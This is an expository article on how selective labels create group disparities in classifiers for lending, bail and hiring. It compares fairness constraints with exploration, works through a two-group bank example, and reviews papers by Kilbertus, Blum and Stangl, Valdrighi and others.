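# Fairness constraints and fair exploration as remedies for group disparities in classifiers

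## How a classifier's decisions limit what it can learn about a group

A classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into classes. In consumer lending, a classifier uses information such as income and past borrowing to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, and approves the loan if the estimate clears a cutoff. Employers screen job candidates with similar models, and some courts consult them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. These models often make more mistakes about some demographic groups than about others, and researchers have proposed many ways to narrow the differences. Two of these proposals are relevant when the decision-maker sees only some of the results of its decisions. A fairness constraint requires the trained model to treat groups nearly alike by some chosen statistic. Exploration means accepting some people whom the model would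 reject, or about whom there is little data, to learn how they turn out.

### Outcomes that exist only for accepted people

A bank learns whether someone will repay a loan only if it makes the loan. Its next classifier therefore trains on past borrowers but has to judge all applicants, including the kinds of people the bank has always refused. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using "label" in the machine-learning sense of a case's true outcome. Other authors call it partial or censored feedback. The original example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will skip a hearing only if a judge releases the defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that courts' risk scores predict missed court dates and new crimes, but nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have done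 either. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same problem in diagnostic testing, child welfare assessment, hiring, student placement, financial auditing and content moderation.

Lenders have long known about this problem, and many practise "reject inference", in which they guess how rejected applicants would have performed and add the guesses to the training data. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) quotes the FDIC, a US bank regulator, describing this as the usual procedure for bank-issued credit cards. But lenders base these guesses mostly on the applicants they accepted. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) developed an improved version of reject inference and still concluded that the method has only modest potential to improve credit scores. They gained more by correcting how a lender evaluates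 its model, and profit rose by about eight percent when they used the corrected evaluation to set the acceptance rate.

### The feedback loop

Missing outcomes are a bigger problem when they are missing unevenly across groups. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, describe how this happens. Suppose a bank's classifier overestimates one group's default risk. The bank then lends to a smaller share of that group and collects fewer repayment records from it. The next classifier has little data for estimating the group's risk and may repeat the error or make it worse, so the bank again lends to few members of the group. Retraining does not necessarily break this loop. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that a model retrained only on data from accepted people can end up as far from the right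 one as the range of allowed models permits, even if the population never changes.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, write down exactly which data a past decision rule leaves behind. Let x stand for an applicant's recorded features, g for the applicant's group, and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the person repays. Let π(x, g) be the probability that the past rule accepted such a person. The training data then follow the distribution

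P′(x, g, y) ∝ P(x, g, y) × π(x, g)

where P is the true distribution over all applicants and ∝ means "proportional to". Each kind of applicant appears in the data in proportion to how common it is, multiplied by its chance of acceptance. If a bank tossed a fair coin for every applicant, π would be one half everywhere, the factor would cancel, and the training data would mirror the population. With a fixed cutoff, π is 1 above the line and 0 below it. Everybody below the line disappears from the data, and further years of lending under the same cutoff add nothing about them.

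Among people with the same x and g, the repayment rate in the training data equals the true one, because π depends only on x and g. Selection changes only how often each kind of applicant appears. So a bank can eventually learn the right rate for any kind of applicant it accepts now and then. (This fails if a loan officer also acts on impressions that aren't in the file, since accepted and rejected people with identical records may then repay at different rates.) The bank can't learn the rate for kinds of applicant it never accepts, and it learns little about those it accepts so rarely that few records accumulate.

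### A bank with two groups

The following example is invented, but its proportions follow a simulation by Kilbertus and colleagues, in which a new bank's applicants are 80% white and 20% black and the bank makes money only if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. In the example, 1,000 people apply for loans, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The bank sorts each group into three bands by credit score and accepts a band when it expects a repayment rate of at least 70%.

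| Group | Score band | Applicants | True repayment rate | Bank's estimate | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | High | 400 | 90% | 90% | Accept |
| A | Middle | 240 | 75% | 75% | Accept |
| A | Low | 160 | 50% | 50% | Reject |
| B | High | 40 | 90% | 90% | Accept |
| B | Middle | 80 | 80% | 60% | Reject |
| B | Low | 80 | 72% | 40% | Reject |

The bank estimates repayment rates correctly for group A and for group B's high scorers, but badly underestimates the rate for the other 160 members of group B. About 122 of them would repay, but the bank never lends to them, so it gets no data to correct its estimate. A bank that knew the true rates would lend to all of group B, whose members repay slightly more often overall than group A's (79% against 78%). If a repaid loan earns 0.3 and a default loses 0.7, as a break-even repayment rate of 70% implies, the bank earns 100 from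 its current loans and forgoes another 9.6 by rejecting these 160 people.

The classifier's training data now consist of 640 records from group A and 40 from group B. Group B makes up a fifth of the applicants but only 6% of the data, and all 40 of its records come from the top band.

Those 40 records show group B's borrowers repaying at 90%, compared with 84% for group A's, because the bank approved only the strongest applicants from group B. A model that relied on group membership and ignored the score would learn to prefer group B. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* reports a more general argument by the economists Rambachan and Roth that, under certain conditions, past bias against a group leads a model trained on approved applicants to favour that group. The loop described above is therefore one of several possible outcomes. The direction of the error depends on how a model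 extrapolates from the people in its data to the people outside it, and in the example the bank extrapolates pessimistically.

### Measuring the disparity

Demographic parity asks for equal acceptance rates. With d = 1 for an accepted applicant, the condition is

P(d = 1 | group A) = P(d = 1 | group B)

and the difference between the two sides is the statistical rate disparity. The bank accepts 640 of 800 people in group A and 40 of 200 in group B, so the rates are 80% and 20% and the gap is 60 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to this measure. It rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups really do repay at different rates. A lender can also satisfy it by picking qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match, and they warned that this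 can happen naturally when the second group has little or no training data. Under selective labels, that is the normal condition of a group the lender has mostly rejected.

Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only the people who would repay:

P(d = 1 | y = 1, group A) = P(d = 1 | y = 1, group B)

A group's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of its qualified members who get accepted. Group A has 620 people who would repay, and the bank accepts 540 of them, a TPR of 87%. In group B, it accepts 36 of the roughly 158 who would repay, a TPR of 23%. The TPR disparity between the groups is 64 percentage points.

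A third quantity, the false discovery rate (FDR), concerns the lender's losses more than fairness. It is the share of accepted people who turn out to be unqualified, P(y = 0 | d = 1). In the example, 104 of 680 borrowers default, so the FDR is 15%. Keswani and colleagues require the FDR to stay below a chosen limit α in every round of decisions. They argue that a default usually costs a lender much more than a repaid loan earns, and that no bank would accept years of heavy losses to get better data later.

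The three measures require different information. A bank can compute acceptance rates from its decisions alone. It can compute the FDR from its borrowers' repayment records, since the FDR covers only people who received loans. It cannot compute true positive rates, because it does not know how many of the people it rejected would have repaid.

If the bank computes the TPRs from the outcomes it has, it counts only people who got loans. In each group, it therefore finds that it accepted 100% of the members known to have repaid, so the measured TPR gap is zero while the true gap is 64 points. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the equal opportunity gap measured on accepted people is always zero, whatever the decision rule. The paper also shows the practical effect in a lending simulation. Three fairness-seeking algorithms that measured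 the gap on accepted people left true TPR gaps of 0.30, 0.37 and 0.41, while an algorithm with no fairness aim left 0.38. When the algorithm that had left a gap of 0.37 was given everyone's true outcome, it reduced the gap to 0.05. The simulation is simple, with ten credit scores that rise after a repayment and fall after a default, but comparing the same algorithm with and without the missing outcomes isolates their effect quite well.

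A bank might instead test a new rule on the records left by its old one. The gap is then no longer zero by construction, since the new rule can reject some past borrowers. It can still mislead. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, analysed rules that achieve equal TPRs on the known outcomes, and asked what gap remains among all applicants. They call the remainder residual unfairness, and it equals

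Δ(A) − Δ(B), where Δ(g) = TPR of group g among all applicants − TPR of group g among people with known outcomes

The remainder is zero only if the old decisions distorted both groups' rates by the same amount. The formula also applies to the bank's current rule, which scores 100% for both groups on known outcomes. The distortion is 87 − 100 = −13 points for group A and 23 − 100 = −77 points for group B. The difference between these is the 64-point gap that is missing from the records.

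### Two remedies and three positions

In its usual form, a fairness constraint turns training into a restricted search. Among all models for which

|s(A) − s(B)| ≤ ω

the procedure picks the one that performs best on the training data. Here s(g) is the chosen statistic for group g, such as its acceptance rate or TPR, and ω is a small tolerance. Kilbertus and colleagues use a softer version that subtracts a penalty, (λ/2) × (s(A) − s(B))², from the lender's utility, so that a larger λ buys more equality at a higher price. Their statistic for equal opportunity is the share of a whole group that is both qualified and accepted, which matches the TPR comparison only when the groups contain equal shares of qualified people. In either version, a constraint on TPRs needs outcomes, and Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, state plainly that they check the requirement on the biased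 training data, because a learner has no other data to check it on.

Exploration acts on π, the chance of acceptance. Kilbertus and colleagues define an exploring policy as one with π(x, g) > 0 for every kind of applicant that occurs in the population. A bank could also explore without randomness by approving every n-th applicant it would otherwise refuse. Fair exploration lets the sampling also depend on group membership, so that a group with few known outcomes gets more of the trial acceptances. A fairness constraint can itself produce implicit exploration, because a bank pushed to accept more of group B also learns how some of those people repay.

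Researchers take three positions on which remedy is needed. The first is that constraints suffice. Blum and Stangl proved that for several kinds of biased data, including one they relate to selective labels, training under an equal opportunity constraint recovers the most accurate classifier for the true population. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the result to other constraints and more general data. Kilbertus and colleagues hold that exploration is needed because the outcomes a fixed cutoff produces may be insufficient for finding the best rule, with or without a fairness requirement. Keswani and colleagues would use both, arguing that a constraint ensures fairness only over the kinds of applicant whose outcomes the lender has already seen often enough, and that fairness for the rest requires exploration directed at under-represented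 groups.

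## The case that fairness constraints are enough

### How a constraint enters training

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to run the restricted search described earlier with almost any learning method. For two groups, they split the constraint into two limits, s(A) − s(B) ≤ ω and s(B) − s(A) ≤ ω, and replace these with prices, λ₁ and λ₂, which can't be negative. The quantity to minimise becomes

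L(h, λ) = err(h) + λ₁ × [s(A) − s(B) − ω] + λ₂ × [s(B) − s(A) − ω]

where err(h) is the share of training cases that model h gets wrong, and s and ω are the fairness statistic and the tolerance, as before.

The algorithm alternates between finding the model with the smallest L at the current penalty weights and raising the weight on any limit that model breaks. After enough rounds, it returns a random mixture of the models it has found, whose training error is as close as the user likes to the lowest possible under the constraint. The penalty term of Kilbertus and colleagues works similarly, except that the lender sets the weight in advance.

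When the λ values are fixed, finding h is ordinary training with some cases weighted more than others. If group A has the higher acceptance rate, each acceptance in group B gets a bonus of λ₁ divided by the size of group B, and each acceptance in group A gets a penalty of λ₁ divided by the size of group A. Most learning methods can weight cases like this. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of summaries of bias-mitigation methods, notes that the version in the software library Fairlearn works with any model with standard fit and predict functions. When s is the TPR, the bonuses and penalties apply only to people whose records show that they repaid.

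The bank from the previous section accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Suppose it must now accept both groups at the same rate, and maximises expected profit within that constraint. By its own estimates, a loan to group B's middle band loses 0.10 on average, and a loan to group A's middle band earns 0.05. Raising group B's rate by one percentage point takes two extra loans and costs 0.20. Lowering group A's rate by one point takes eight refusals and costs 0.40. So the bank first accepts all of group B's middle band, which brings that group to 60%. Going further would mean lending to the low band at an expected loss of 0.30 per loan, so the bank lowers group A's rate to 60% by accepting only a random third of its middle band.

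The bank expects its profit to fall from 100 to 84, but it still earns 100 because group B's middle band repays at 80% rather than the 60% the bank had estimated. The TPRs are now 67.7% for group A and 63.5% for group B, so the true gap has shrunk from 64 points to about 4.

Constraints are appealing in practice because they reduce the disparity in the first round, without the bank setting aside any loans as experiments (the new repayment records from group B are a by-product). The bank can also check compliance using only its own decisions. US employment regulators have a similar test, the "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer with the bank's original rates would be at 25%. Agarwal and colleagues' classifier needs people's group membership only during training, which helps where a decision-maker can't use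 it afterwards.

The example is favourable, though, because the two groups repay at almost the same rate and the bank's estimates for group B were too low. If those estimates had been right, the 80 new loans would have lost 8, and the bank would have given up another 8 by turning away profitable borrowers in group A.

### The recovery theorem

Blum and Stangl's recovery result makes a stronger case for equal opportunity, because it can hold even when the data are badly biased in unknown ways.

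In their model, group B makes up a share r of the population. The best classifier accepts the same fraction of each group, and each person's outcome contradicts its decision with probability η, which is below one half and the same for everyone. The groups therefore contain equal shares of qualified people. Group A's data are accurate. Group B's data suffer from two kinds of bias:

- **Under-representation bias:** a qualified member of group B stays in the training data with probability β₁, and an unqualified member with probability β₀.
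- **Labelling bias:** each qualified member who stays has a probability ν of appearing in the data as unqualified.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are in group B, η is 20%, and the best classifier accepts half of each group. Of the 100 people it accepts in group B, 80 are qualified and 20 are not. If β₁ is 0.1, β₀ is 1 and ν is 0, the data retain about 8 of the qualified people and all 20 of the unqualified. Unconstrained training will therefore produce a classifier that rejects all of group B, since this appears to make 12 fewer mistakes than the best classifier.

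Under an equal opportunity constraint, a model that rejects every qualified member of group B must also reject every qualified member of group A. The best classifier for group A accepts 320 qualified people and 80 unqualified ones, so rejecting all 400 adds a net 240 mistakes, far too many to justify avoiding 12 in group B.

The theorem says that, with enough data, constrained training finds the best classifier if

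(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The upper inequality ensures that, on the biased data, rejecting everyone looks worse than using the best classifier. The lower inequality ensures that accepting everyone also looks worse. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold for any β₁ and β₀ above zero and any ν below one.

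The proof first shows that the best classifier satisfies the constraint on the biased data. The bias removes or mislabels qualified members of group B without regard to their features, so those who remain are a random sample of the group's qualified members, and the classifier accepts the same share of them as before. Next, Blum and Stangl take any other pair of rules, one per group, that satisfies the constraint. They show how to adjust the pair, without adding apparent mistakes, until it is either too strict or too lenient towards both groups by the same amount. The number of apparent mistakes then changes linearly with that amount, so it is lowest at one end of the range. This leaves only the best classifier, rejecting everyone and accepting everyone, and the two inequalities rule out the last two.

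Other corrections do less well in this model. Reweighting group B's qualified cases to match group A's proportions works against either bias alone but can fail when both are present. Demographic parity fails even when the features predict outcomes perfectly. If half of each group is qualified and half of group B's qualified members are missing from the data, the best classifier accepts a third of group B's remaining cases and half of group A's, which violates demographic parity.

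### Extensions and tests

Sharma showed that η can vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit that is less than one half. The result also holds for any population if the classifier may decline to decide the most uncertain cases. A further version covers any family of models, but only if group B's qualified and unqualified members remain in the data at nearly equal rates, so it does not apply to the severe, one-sided bias in the example above.

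Two of these extensions are harder to assess. Sharma gives an exact condition under which demographic parity also recovers the best classifier, but cases like the counterexample meet that condition, so the equal opportunity result is safer to rely on. Sharma also finds that recovery fails in the limit if the bias recurs every round, and gives a maximum number of rounds for which recovery is possible. With r and η at 20% and up to half of the cases removed each round, the maximum is two. This looks too low when the bias only removes cases, because removing half of them three times is the same as removing seven eighths once, which the original theorem allows.

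Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, studied training data that contain groups in the wrong proportions. They used equalized odds, which requires a classifier to accept qualified people at the same rate in every group, and to do the same for unqualified people. In simulations, they reduced one group's share of the training data from half to as little as 2%. The constrained classifier's accuracy on a balanced population barely changed, while a nearly unconstrained classifier's accuracy fell to about 75% when the share was 2%. They also tested the constraint on COMPAS data, which record whether US defendants reoffended. It raised accuracy from 63.4% to 65.2% on a test set with equal numbers from each group, but lowered it from 66.8% to 66.0% on a test set that resembled the training data.

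These gains are small, and the paper also proves that requiring equal error rates lowers overall accuracy if the population's mix of groups is close to the training data's mix.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) tested equalized odds on finite synthetic datasets. Recovering from under-representation took a considerable amount of data even for fairly simple models. With smaller datasets and mild to moderate bias, the constrained model did no better than an unconstrained one. It also performed poorly under other kinds of bias. When the groups contain different shares of qualified people, the best classifier violates equalized odds, so training under that constraint can't find it.

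### When a whole kind of applicant has no outcomes

A lender's cutoff and the bias in the theorem remove people from the data in different ways. The bank example meets only some of the theorem's conditions.

| Condition | In the bank example |
| --- | --- |
| The groups contain equal shares of qualified people | Nearly holds (78% and 79%) |
| Group A is large enough | Holds (80% of applicants) |
| Outcomes are equally uncertain for everyone | Fails, though Sharma relaxes this |
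| Every qualified member of group B has some chance of being in the data | Fails for the middle and low bands |
| That chance doesn't depend on features | Fails, because it depends on the score |

The bank has outcomes for about 23% of group B's repayers and 9% of its defaulters. The shortage alone would not prevent recovery if these were random samples, but they all come from the top band. On the known outcomes, the bank's current rule and a rule that also accepts the rest of group B both accept every repayer in each group and make the same mistakes. The equal opportunity constraint therefore allows both, and nothing in the training data favours the better one. The proof requires the best classifier to make strictly fewer apparent mistakes than its rivals, but here it ties with the current rule, which rejects 80% of group B.

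Kallus and Zhou found a similar problem in real data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, where police records cover only the people officers stopped. They trained a model to choose whom to search for weapons and adjusted it so that it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group in those records. They estimated that, across the city's population, the same model would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% to 15% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. The estimate assumes that, within a precinct and racial group, the people officers stopped resemble those they didn't.

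The same paper offers a fix that keeps the constraint. If a lender has kept the files of its rejected applicants, it can estimate each kind of applicant's chance of acceptance and weight each known outcome by one over that chance. If the lender accepts one in ten applicants of some kind, each one who repays counts as ten people, and the weighted TPRs estimate the TPRs for all applicants. This could work well where past decisions varied, for example because some loan officers were more lenient than others. It doesn't work for group B's middle band, because those applicants' chance of acceptance is zero and the bank can't divide by it.

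### Constraining the gap with predicted outcomes

Valdrighi and colleagues, in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. They use the real outcome for anyone accepted and a model's guess for anyone rejected, and constrain the gap computed from both. For equal opportunity, they proved that the TPR computed this way is

estimated TPR(g) = true TPR(g) × [1 − q(g) × ε(g) / m(g)]

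where q(g) is the share of group g that the lender rejects, ε(g) is how much the model overestimates repayment among those rejected, and m(g) is the share of the group that repays according to the real and predicted outcomes combined.

The bank predicts that half of the 160 people it rejects in group B would repay, when 76% actually would. So ε is −0.26, q is 0.8 and m is 0.58, and group B's TPR appears to be 31% when it is really 23%. The estimated gap is 56 points, which is fairly close to the true 64 and far better than the zero the bank gets by looking only at accepted people. But if the bank predicted that none of the 160 would repay, group B's TPR would appear to be 100%, and group A would seem to be disadvantaged.

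A guarantee about the true gap therefore requires a limit on the model's errors among rejected people, which the lender can't observe. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate these errors from accepted people, giving more weight to kinds of applicant that are common among those now rejected and rare among those accepted under any earlier policy. If the estimated gap and the distortion the model could cause are each below roughly ω/2, the true gap is below ω with high probability. The exact limits are somewhat tighter for equal opportunity. The lender can meet these conditions by improving the model, or by rejecting fewer people from groups the model predicts poorly.

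The guarantee assumes that repayment depends only on recorded features, that this relationship stays the same over time, and that the model isn't too complex for the amount of data. Most importantly, it assumes that every kind of applicant the lender now rejects had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy.

Their algorithm, SELLF, learns a lending policy by trial and error. It subtracts a penalty when the estimated gap exceeds ω/2, and another when the weights on rarely accepted kinds of applicant grow large. In the lending simulation described earlier, with ω set to 0.05, it compared as follows with an algorithm that only maximises profit and a fairness algorithm that sees everyone's true outcome:

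| Algorithm | True TPR gap | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit only | 0.38 | 625 |
| Fairness algorithm with all outcomes | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |
| SELLF with some certain rejections | 0.05 | 326 |

SELLF nearly closed the gap without seeing the missing outcomes, but gave up about 60% of the profit. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained each algorithm only once and then ran it ten times. A policy can also be bad even if the gap is small. In a bail simulation with the same fairness measure, the version with certain rejections had a gap of zero because it denied bail to everyone.

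SELLF also decides at random, using a probability of acceptance that it assigns to each applicant. A penalty on large weights discourages it from setting any probability close to zero. When the researchers removed that penalty in a related test, the largest weight for the disadvantaged group rose above 150. The version with guaranteed rejections turns away anyone whose probability is below 25%, so the method can survive some violation of its main assumption, at least in this simulation. Valdrighi and colleagues say that the assumption fits with the need for active exploration. Their guarantee for the whole population therefore depends on exploratory acceptances, which a constraint was meant to make unnecessary.

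## The case that exploration is needed

A lender may need to seek out new outcomes for two reasons. It may have no recorded outcomes for some kinds of applicant, so retraining can't correct its mistakes about them. Or it may have outcomes for a group, but too few to fit a good model or check whether the model treats the group equally.

### How a strict rule stays strict

Kilbertus and colleagues prove several results about lenders that learn only from their own borrowers. If c is the break-even repayment rate, a policy π earns, per applicant,

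u(π) = average of π(x, g) × [P(y = 1 | x, g) − c]

In the bank example, c is 0.7, so a loan to someone in group B's middle band, who repays with probability 80%, adds 0.10 to the utility. The lender maximises this utility minus the fairness penalty described earlier.

Their Proposition 1 concerns a bank that looks for the best rule using the records its current rule produced. If the current rule never accepts some kind of applicant who repays at a rate above c, then at least one of the rules that score highest on those records is worse, across all applicants, than the best rule. Decisions about people outside the records affect neither the measured utility nor the measured penalty, so the bank can change any top-scoring rule to reject all of those people without lowering its score. In the example, the current rule ties on the records with a rule that also accepts the rest of group B, although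 the second rule would actually earn 9.6 more.

This result shows only that a bad rule ties for first place, so a bank whose model happens to extrapolate well could still pick a good one. The proof also assumes that the best rule accepts everyone whose repayment rate is at least c. With a fairness penalty, the best rule may turn away some profitable applicants to bring the groups closer, so the proof fully covers only the case without a penalty.

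A simulation by Kilbertus and colleagues, which is also the source of the proportions in the bank example, illustrates how badly a model can extrapolate. It uses FICO scores, a type of US credit score. For each starting cutoff between 500 and 800, they drew 10,000 scores and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting repayment data. This model estimates the probability of repayment as an S-shaped function of the score. The bank then lent to anyone whose estimated probability was above 70%. Starting cutoffs of 650 or more led to essentially useless lending rules, and collecting more data under the same cutoff would not have helped. Some lower cutoffs led to rules with nearly optimal profits and smaller disparities than the profit-maximising rule.

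The useless rules also satisfied equal opportunity, because a rule that accepts everyone or no one gives both groups the same true positive rate. A small gap in that rate is therefore poor evidence that a lender has learned anything about either group.

Proposition 2 covers a bank that retrains every round. Let R(t) be the kinds of applicant the bank rejects in round t. An update is non-exploring if the bank continues to reject all of them, so that R(t) ⊆ R(t + 1). (The paper prints this inclusion the other way round, but its explanation and proof need this version.) Suppose the first rule rejects everyone the best rule rejects, plus some others. If update t is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δ(t), then

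P(the bank still lacks the best rule after round T) ≥ 1 − [δ(0) + δ(1) + … + δ(T)]

If the set of rejected people never shrinks, anyone wrongly rejected stays rejected. The bank can reach the best rule only if at least one update is exploring, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the δ values. With ten updates and a δ of 1% for each, the probability that the bank still lacks the best rule is at least 90%. After 100 such updates, this lower bound falls to zero, so the result is strong only if exploring updates are very rare.

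Kilbertus and colleagues point out that some common algorithms change a model only when it makes mistakes on its training data. If every borrower repays, such an algorithm finds no mistakes and never relaxes the rule. But most lenders have some defaults, and many models use data about one kind of applicant to make predictions about another. A logistic regression trained on unexpectedly good borrowers just above the cutoff may raise its estimates for people just below it, and the bank will then accept some of them. The bank in the example never relaxes its rule because it estimates each band separately.

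### Whether a constraint can restart learning

Kilbertus and colleagues' conclusion that such learning is "guaranteed to fail" applies only to lenders without fairness constraints. A constraint could make an update exploring by requiring the lender to accept people it used to reject, but whether it does depends on which statistic it constrains.

Enforcing equal opportunity on known outcomes doesn't help in the bank example, because the measured gap is already zero. Constraining a gap measured among accepted people can even hide a disparity. Valdrighi and colleagues describe a lender that is meant to equalise repayment rates between groups. It can pick borrowers with similar repayment rates from each group while the overall rates of the groups remain far apart.

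Demographic parity can make an update exploring because a lender measures it on all applicants. Proposition 1 does not cover this case because its fairness statistics are all computed on the selected data. When the bank had to equalise acceptance rates, it accepted group B's middle band. This made the update exploring, so Proposition 2 no longer applied.

But the effect lasts only one round. The bank now knows that the middle band repays at 80%, but it still believes that group B's low band repays at 40%. It accepts 60% of each group because it estimates that raising both rates by one percentage point would earn 0.40 more from group A but lose 0.60 on group B. It never lends to group B's low band, so its updates are non-exploring again. The bank earns 100 per round, while the best rule with equal acceptance rates would accept 80% of each group and earn 108.8.

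### Exploring policies and inverse propensity weighting

Kilbertus and colleagues prove in Proposition 4 that data from any exploring policy are enough, in principle, to find policies as close as one likes to the best. The lender does this by inverse propensity weighting, the correction that Kallus and Zhou also use (the "propensity" is the chance of acceptance). To evaluate a new policy π with data from an old policy π₀, the lender computes

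estimated u(π) = (1/n) × sum of π(x, g) × (y − c) / π₀(x, g)

where n is the number of applicants and the sum covers only those the old policy accepted. Dividing by π₀ undoes the effect of selection on the data.

Suppose the bank keeps its current rule but also accepts, at random, one in eight of the people it would otherwise reject. In group B, ten people from the middle band and ten from the low band get loans. Suppose eight of the middle-band borrowers and seven of the low-band borrowers repay.

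| Group B band | Loans | Repaid | Chance of acceptance | Weight | Estimated repayers in band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 40 | 36 | 1 | 1 | 36 |
| Middle | 10 | 8 | 1/8 | 8 | 64 |
| Low | 10 | 7 | 1/8 | 8 | 56 |

The estimated total is 156 repayers, close to the true figure of about 158. The bank can now see that its old rule, which accepted only the high band, had a TPR of 36/156, or 23%. Without the weights it would have calculated 36/51, or 71%. The bank can also estimate what it would earn by accepting the whole middle band: 8 × (8 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7) = 8, which is the true value.

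For the low band, the same calculation gives 8 × (7 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7) = 0. One more repayment would have changed the estimate to 8, and one fewer to −8, so the bank learns very little from ten loans. The band's true repayment rate is 72%, and the bank would need about 2,000 loans before the difference from 70% was twice the standard error. For the middle band, it would need about 64. Proposition 4 assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't cover how long learning takes. But the decisions that take longest to get right also matter least to profit, and accepting the whole low band would earn only 1.6 per round.

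An exploring policy must also accept one in eight applicants in group A's low band, and these 20 loans lose about 4. The trial loans to group B earn about 1, so the bank's profit falls from 100 to about 97 while it explores. A lender can limit such losses by capping the share of defaults among accepted applicants, as Keswani and colleagues do, or by exploring only among applicants just below its cutoff.

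Exploring very rarely is cheaper but makes the estimates unstable. If the bank accepted only one in 100 from the middle band, one repaid loan would count as 100 people in a band of 80. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest using records from recent policies, since these are likely to resemble the new one. Valdrighi and colleagues pool records from all K policies used so far and base their weights on the chance that at least one of them would accept the person:

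1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − π_K)

For ten policies that each accept one in eight, this chance is 74%.

### Experiments with exploring policies

Kilbertus and colleagues tested two types of exploring policy. A logistic policy accepts each applicant with a probability that rises with a learned score. A semi-logistic policy accepts everyone the model predicts will repay and randomises decisions only for the rest. The researchers compared both with deterministic rules, which fit a logistic regression to the known outcomes and apply a fixed cutoff. None of the methods had a fairness constraint in the comparisons below.

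In one synthetic dataset, the chance of a good outcome rose steadily with a single score, though not in the shape a logistic regression assumes. The exploring policies found the best cutoff, but the deterministic rules didn't. Compared with the best possible rule, the deterministic rules had larger disparities, while the exploring policies had similar or smaller ones. In another dataset, the profitable applicants fell into two separate score ranges, and the deterministic rules settled on a cutoff that excluded the lower one. The exploring policies earned more, but on these data higher earnings could come with larger disparities.

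The experiment on COMPAS data is closer to a real decision. Each policy chose which defendants to release, and learned whether they were rearrested within two years only if it released them. This ran for 200 rounds of decisions and updates. The groups were defendants recorded as white and all others, and the policies didn't use race as an input. The deterministic rule had slightly higher utility in the first few rounds, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After about 100 rounds their total utility was also higher, even counting what they had lost by exploring. They consistently had smaller disparities on both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Kilbertus and colleagues could remove either disparity completely by adding a fairness penalty to the exploring policies, but this lowered utility somewhat.

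These results support exploration, but they don't isolate its effect. The deterministic rules were trained to predict outcomes, while the exploring policies were trained to maximise utility and used weighted data, so part of the difference may come from the training objective. The unconstrained comparison also can't show whether a deterministic rule with a fairness constraint would have done as well. And the COMPAS data, which the experiment treats as the whole population, probably suffer from selective labels themselves, as Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge.

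### Groups with too few outcomes

Even when a lender has outcomes for every kind of applicant, it may have far fewer for one group. If the groups repay at similar rates, the standard error of each group's estimated rate is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of records. The bank has 40 records for group B and 640 for the other group, so the standard error is about four times larger for group B.

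Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, argue that researchers should find out why a model's errors differ between groups before constraining it. They split each group's expected error into three parts, which gives

gap between groups = | difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance |

"Bias" here has its statistical meaning. Its definition uses the prediction that most models of the same kind would make for each person if each model were trained on a different random dataset.

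| Part | What it measures | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Errors that even the best prediction from the recorded features would make | Recording more features |
| Bias | Errors because the majority prediction differs from the best prediction | A more flexible type of model |
| Variance | Errors because a model trained on one dataset differs from the majority prediction | More training records |

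(For yes-or-no predictions, each person's noise and variance carry a weight that can be negative. If the majority prediction is wrong, for example, random variation sometimes corrects it.)

A fairness constraint usually works by increasing the bias or variance for one group until the groups' errors match. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the groups differ in noise, no model can make their errors equal unless it uses more information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. They conclude that adding bias or variance makes sense only when the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can record additional useful features.

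More records help in some of Chen and colleagues' experiments but not in others. They first predicted from US census data whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates, which is the same as the TPR disparity, fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that with unlimited data this gap would fall to about 4 percentage points, but the gap in false positive rates would remain at about 8 points. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that more detailed job categories might narrow this gap.

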